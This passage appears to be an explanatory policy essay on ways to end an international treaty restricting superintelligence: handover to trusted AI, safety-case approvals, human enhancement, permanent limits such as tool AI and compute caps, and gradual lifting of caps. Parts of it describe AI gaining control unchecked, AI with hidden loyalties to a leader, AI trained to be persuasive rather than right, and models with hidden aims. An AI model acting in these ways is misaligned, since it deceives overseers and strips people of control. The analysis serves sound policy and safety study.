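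Putting off the decision does not guarantee that humans stay in charge. The roadmap predicts that AI companies will never deliberately hand over control, but will keep building more capable AI until people are too slow to follow what it does. In that scenario, control passes to the AI without anyone having checked whether it is ready. This is the best argument for planning a handover, even for people who want to postpone it for a long time.

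The handover could also give one person lasting power. In another of the war games, researchers aligned the AI, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. A president could secretly order that the AI stay loyal to him in a constitutional crisis, and an AI that controlled the armed forces would make him very hard to remove. Kokotajlo relies mainly on keeping several companies in several countries at the same level, and on having them publish how they train their models so that outsiders can look for hidden loyalties. He does not claim this is enough, and says that Plan S, which would stop AI development almost completely, might be better at preventing a concentration of power. Governments could also require several separately built systems to agree before any of them used its authority. That would protect against one corrupted system, though again not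 against a flaw they all shared.

Finally, an AI can be honest and hard-working and still reason badly about questions that have no agreed method. In the scenario's later chapters, superintelligent AI helps to settle problems such as how to define torture and slavery, and which experiences count as negative. In the discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one reader pointed out that the plan includes no explanation of how AI becomes competent at philosophy and seems to rest on the assumption that this competence comes automatically with intelligence. One author agreed that it may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished that the team had thought about it more carefully. The author hopes that many people will work with human-level AI for years and make progress on the problem during that time.

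There is some reason for doubt, because developers improve AI fastest where they can check its answers. They can reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but nobody can check an answer about the value of a future life in the same way. An AI trained on human judgments of such answers might learn to be persuasive rather than right. It would need little philosophy to refuse an unprovoked nuclear launch, but a great deal to decide what a superintelligence should want. Alexander would have the trusted AI judge when to build one.

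## Other proposed exits: safety cases, human enhancement and permanent limits

A handover to trusted AI is one proposed way out of a treaty. Under the other proposals, people keep the decision. An international body could let development resume step by step, governments could wait until humans are more capable, or the limits could be permanent.

### Resumption by permission

MIRI's agreement has no end date and describes the exit only briefly. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sketches six stages. In the fifth, the world works on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power, and in the sixth it applies the solutions and builds superintelligence. Other members could speak at a review conference every three years, but the limits would continue unless both the United States and China wanted to loosen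 them. Requiring both governments to agree protects against a rash exit, but it also lets either one block an exit that would be safe.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone disagreed online about whether this counts as an exit plan. Arnold thought it was at least as good as Plan A's, because the agreement creates a body that can change the rules and use its judgment once developers produce credible safety cases. He saw little point in specifying more now, because later officials will know more. Larsen replied that a body approving new models would in effect be running Plan A. He objected that in the years before that, MIRI's research limits would slow the work that a safety case depends on. He also thinks a safety case based on containment, like Plan A's, is enough.

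Arnold is right about procedure, since Plan A has no agreed test for approval either. Larsen's objection is more serious, though, because a body can approve only the cases that someone can write. Researchers can build a containment case with existing models. But MIRI wants a consensus that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, which researchers would have to reach by studying much weaker systems.

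Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would plan for approvals from the start. In a March 2026 essay, he argues for a series of stages rather than a single pause that ends when somebody solves alignment. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each step up in capability, and restraint would continue afterwards. Officials could adjust the standard over time, for instance if unapproved projects were catching up.

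### Who would judge a safety case

Carlsmith thinks this could work within one country much as aviation regulation does. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers show their designs to it but not to each other. An AI regulator could similarly read a company's secret methods and approve or reject its next model without ever controlling a model itself.

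Rival powers have no neutral regulator. If an American company's safety case described its best algorithms, the US government would assume that any Chinese official who read it would pass them to the Chinese government. A leak would end the American lead and also help any covert project, so each approval could shorten how long the treaty lasts.

Carlsmith sees a few ways around this, none of them easy. The parties could share all their methods, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage before it knew whether the treaty would last. They could refuse all approvals, but then the treaty would have no exit. AI systems might check a safety case and report only the verdict, though both governments would first have to trust those systems. Or one country could become strong enough to impose the limits on everyone else. It would not need to show its rivals anything,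 but it would hold enormous power over them.

That concentration of power is Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint. Rivals can't easily separate the judge from the developer, which may push them towards a single joint project. Whoever ran it would control the only advanced AI in the world. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date limits abuse, but it also sets a fixed time when the treaty could collapse.

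Successful safety research could weaken the treaty. Carlsmith points out that a race to superintelligence need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country that races and wins faces a 50 per cent risk of human extinction, while the risk is only 10 per cent if neither side races. Suppose a country values a world it dominates at 1, a shared world at 0.8 and extinction at 0. Racing alone is worth 0.5 to it, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The country therefore does better to hold back as long as its rival does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

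If research cuts the two risks to 10 and 2 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.9 and restraint about 0.78, so the country does better by racing. A treaty that countries had kept out of fear would then need strong inspection and penalties just when the first approvals were due.

### How much evidence to wait for

Carlsmith also warns against demanding something close to proof before development resumes, because waiting has its own harms. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at about 0.1 per cent a year. Another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by enough to outweigh these harms.

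Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence today would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting removes 4 percentage points, the second removes 3.2, and so on. The last row of the table uses the added risk calculated for extending Plan A, which is about 3 percentage points a year if half of all treaty collapses end in disaster.

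| Cost of waiting that governments count | Points a year | Best length of wait | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other existential risks | 0.1 | 17 years | 0.5 per cent |
| Deaths of people now alive | 0.75 | 8 years | 3.4 per cent |
| Collapse of the treaty | 3 | 2 years | 12.8 per cent |

The starting risk and the speed of research are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A high standard of evidence makes sense if the treaty is likely to last, but if it is fragile, governments may have to accept a much weaker safety case or see the treaty fail while they wait. Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would be worthwhile, and possibly many more, if people give proper weight to future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive today, arrived at a few years at most.

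### Waiting for more capable people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that even today's best researchers could align a superintelligence. In their plan, as Carlsmith describes it, governments would stop AI development and use the time to make people more intelligent. The enhanced people would then solve alignment, and the treaty could end.

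The most developed route to human enhancement is genetic. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a researcher who works on enhancement thought that engineering embryos for higher intelligence would quite likely succeed within a couple of decades. Another participant considered a gain of two standard deviations (30 IQ points) very likely and three to six fairly likely, even in the first generation. Today about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average. Altering adults looks much harder, because the adult brain has fixed or pruned many of its connections. The enhancement researcher once published a hopeful proposal for editing genes in adult brains but now thinks it needs major breakthroughs.

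Enhancing embryos would also take decades to help with research, because the children have to grow up. If the method takes 20 years to develop and the first people to benefit start research at 25, they begin work 45 years after the treaty is signed. At a 6.3 per cent yearly risk of failure, the rate implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A, a treaty has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. Training efficiency would also have to improve very slowly. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to still block, after 45 years, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, the compute needed could fall by no more than 1.15-fold a year.

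Brain emulation might be faster. Scientists would copy the working structure of a human brain into a computer closely enough to preserve the person's abilities and motives. Emulated researchers could run at high speed and in many copies, so they would not be scarce in the way that gifted children are. Carlsmith thinks the technology is quite far off, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large programme could speed up progress considerably. AI could also help. But both the AI and the emulations would need a lot of computing power, so a treaty that dismantled the chip industry would probably rule out this exit.

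Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubts that enhancement should be central to a plan. He thinks raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations would take at least 30 years, and is very unlikely to happen even within 60. Many parents would want to see the first enhanced children reach adulthood before choosing the procedure. He also questions whether smarter people would be more careful. Many of the people now racing at OpenAI and Anthropic are highly intelligent, and an enhanced generation might also race, and do so faster. Brain implants could even damage their users' judgment.

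The reader he was answering thought most enhanced people would oppose a race and stop the minority who wanted one. The reader added that if everyone were three standard deviations less intelligent, probably no one would ever have noticed the danger. That is a fair reason to expect some benefit from enhancement, but it doesn't show that people's understanding of the danger would grow faster than their ability to create it.

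Alignment research might need only a few hundred enhanced people, so it would not have to wait for a whole population to change. These researchers would still have to convince officials who could not follow their work, a problem similar to the one with research by AI. Carlsmith adds that enhanced humans might seek power for themselves. Larsen treats enhancement as a fallback for Plan A if people can't get useful safety work out of AI that they control.

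### Limits meant to last

Another group of proposals would keep only the most dangerous kind of AI off limits. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the March 2025 edition of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. He would permit what he calls tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties. Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a powerful general model that can't act independently.

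Developers who combined all three would face strict liability for any harm, and in some cases their executives would face personal criminal liability. Licensing would follow, and developers would have to guarantee that the most capable systems would be safe and controllable before building them. Two hard caps would back up these rules. The total compute behind any model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second.

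The second cap is unusual because most treaty proposals do not limit inference. It is also generous, since a model with one trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so a system at the limit could produce 50 million tokens a second.

The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. It would keep a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today out of reach for 1.5 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and for about eight months if they improve tenfold. If superintelligence needs a hundred times as much compute, the cap would keep it out of reach for 5.7 years at the slower rate and 2.7 years at the faster one.

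Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain over a decade as hardware gets cheaper, and says better algorithms may require lower ones. If compute stops being a useful guide to danger, regulators would have to rely on measured capabilities or risks instead. He does not set a schedule for either change.

He proposes enforcing the limits through the chips themselves. A chip could be designed not to work in a large cluster, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Regulators could then lower a cap by changing the licences, without having to find smaller and smaller clusters. He believes that current chips already have the features a first version needs, but MIRI's team thinks their security would probably not withstand a determined state. Unregistered chips would also escape a new licensing rule.

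Unlike a compute cap, the ban on combining the three properties doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. But a user can get around it by connecting a passive model to software that lets it plan and act, which is roughly how companies already build AI agents. Some agents on sale in 2026 arguably have all three properties to a considerable degree, so governments would have to either withdraw products that customers rely on or set the ban's threshold high enough to allow them.

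Aguirre's limits also may not be permanent. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he writes of not replacing humanity with machines "at least for a while". Later, people might choose to build general AI that they could control, or even let machines run the world. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision after a worldwide discussion, but gives no procedure for making it.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three colleagues, proposes three stages. The first aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second would build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and the third would develop powerful AI that stays under human control. This order is sensible because lasting institutions take longer to build than initial national bans. But the later stages depend on the first, which would have to slow algorithmic progress drastically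 to last 20 years.

Carlsmith regards both a pause and tool AI as temporary stages. A permanent limit would have to be enforced indefinitely, and enforcement would become more intrusive as dangerous training needed less equipment. He expects tool AI to provide fewer of superintelligence's benefits than Aguirre hopes, and thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that governments could permanently stop everyone from building it.

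Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Barnett of MIRI), made a stronger version of this argument in 2023. Nearly all governments would gain from eliminating tax havens, but they have failed to do it because each country can profit by refusing to cooperate. AI offers a far larger profit. He concluded that holding AI back for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Scott Alexander thought such a treaty would fail long before it led to tyranny, since voters would turn against it once it affected their laptops. On either view, a limit based on compute is unlikely to be both permanent and tolerable.

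### Lifting a cap without a jump

Lifting a temporary cap can itself be dangerous, because an overhang builds up while the cap is in place. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring overhang by how many orders of magnitude of training compute the leading developers could quickly add if they were free to.

Overhang causes a jump only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way round it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been, instead of resuming at their old pace from where they stopped.

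The first condition is easy to meet. A treaty could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike down the law behind it, or a new government could repeal it. A rival's unexpected success could also frighten a country into leaving, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the United States in 1957.

The second is less certain. AI Impacts expects only partial catch-up. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a team that had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Under a cap, developers would also miss the income, investment and new staff that progress brings.

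These obstacles would slow a return to MIRI's starting point less than they would slow progress beyond it. Companies trained models with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before any treaty, and many of their engineers would still remember how. If governments abolished a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after ten years, the first 500-fold increase in training compute could come quickly. Limits on hardware would slow it, while Plan A's growing stock of chips would speed it up, as Tom Davidson's arithmetic shows.

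Governments can avoid the first condition by raising the cap gradually. If they want effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow by a factor *s* each year, and algorithms improve by a factor *g*, the cap can grow by only

c = s / g a year.

Suppose governments will accept threefold growth a year. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, the cap can double annually and would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP in about 13 years. If algorithms improve threefold, the cap can't rise at all, because better algorithms alone account for all the accepted growth. If they improve faster still, officials would have to lower the cap even while letting AI advance. A higher cap would also make larger experiments legal, which might speed up algorithmic research, so officials would need to keep measuring *g* and revising the schedule.

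A gradual exit therefore means keeping the treaty's inspectors and chip registers for a decade or more after governments decide to resume. It doesn't help if the treaty collapses, which is when a sudden jump is most likely.

Matthew Barnett argued that overhang may lead governments to keep extending a pause they meant to be short. Everyone can foresee a jump in capabilities when the limits end, and it grows with every year they last, so ending them looks more dangerous each time governments consider it. If governments also demand proof that new AI is safe, they may wait for decades, since a model could have hidden aims. He put the chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end, at between 10 and 50 per cent.

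Temporary pauses on other technologies have sometimes been lifted and sometimes become permanent. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed them under safety rules. Germany suspended several nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension led to a complete phase-out. The biologists could restart with small experiments, but AI developers could do the same only if governments raised the cap on training runs in small steps.

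Raising the cap in small steps would answer much of Barnett's worry, and he accepts that governments might choose to do this. The first increase could be only twofold or threefold, and officials could test the resulting models before allowing another. If the tests went badly, officials could lower the cap again, but they might not be able to recall the models that developers had already trained. Even a small step would therefore need a safety case for the models it might produce.
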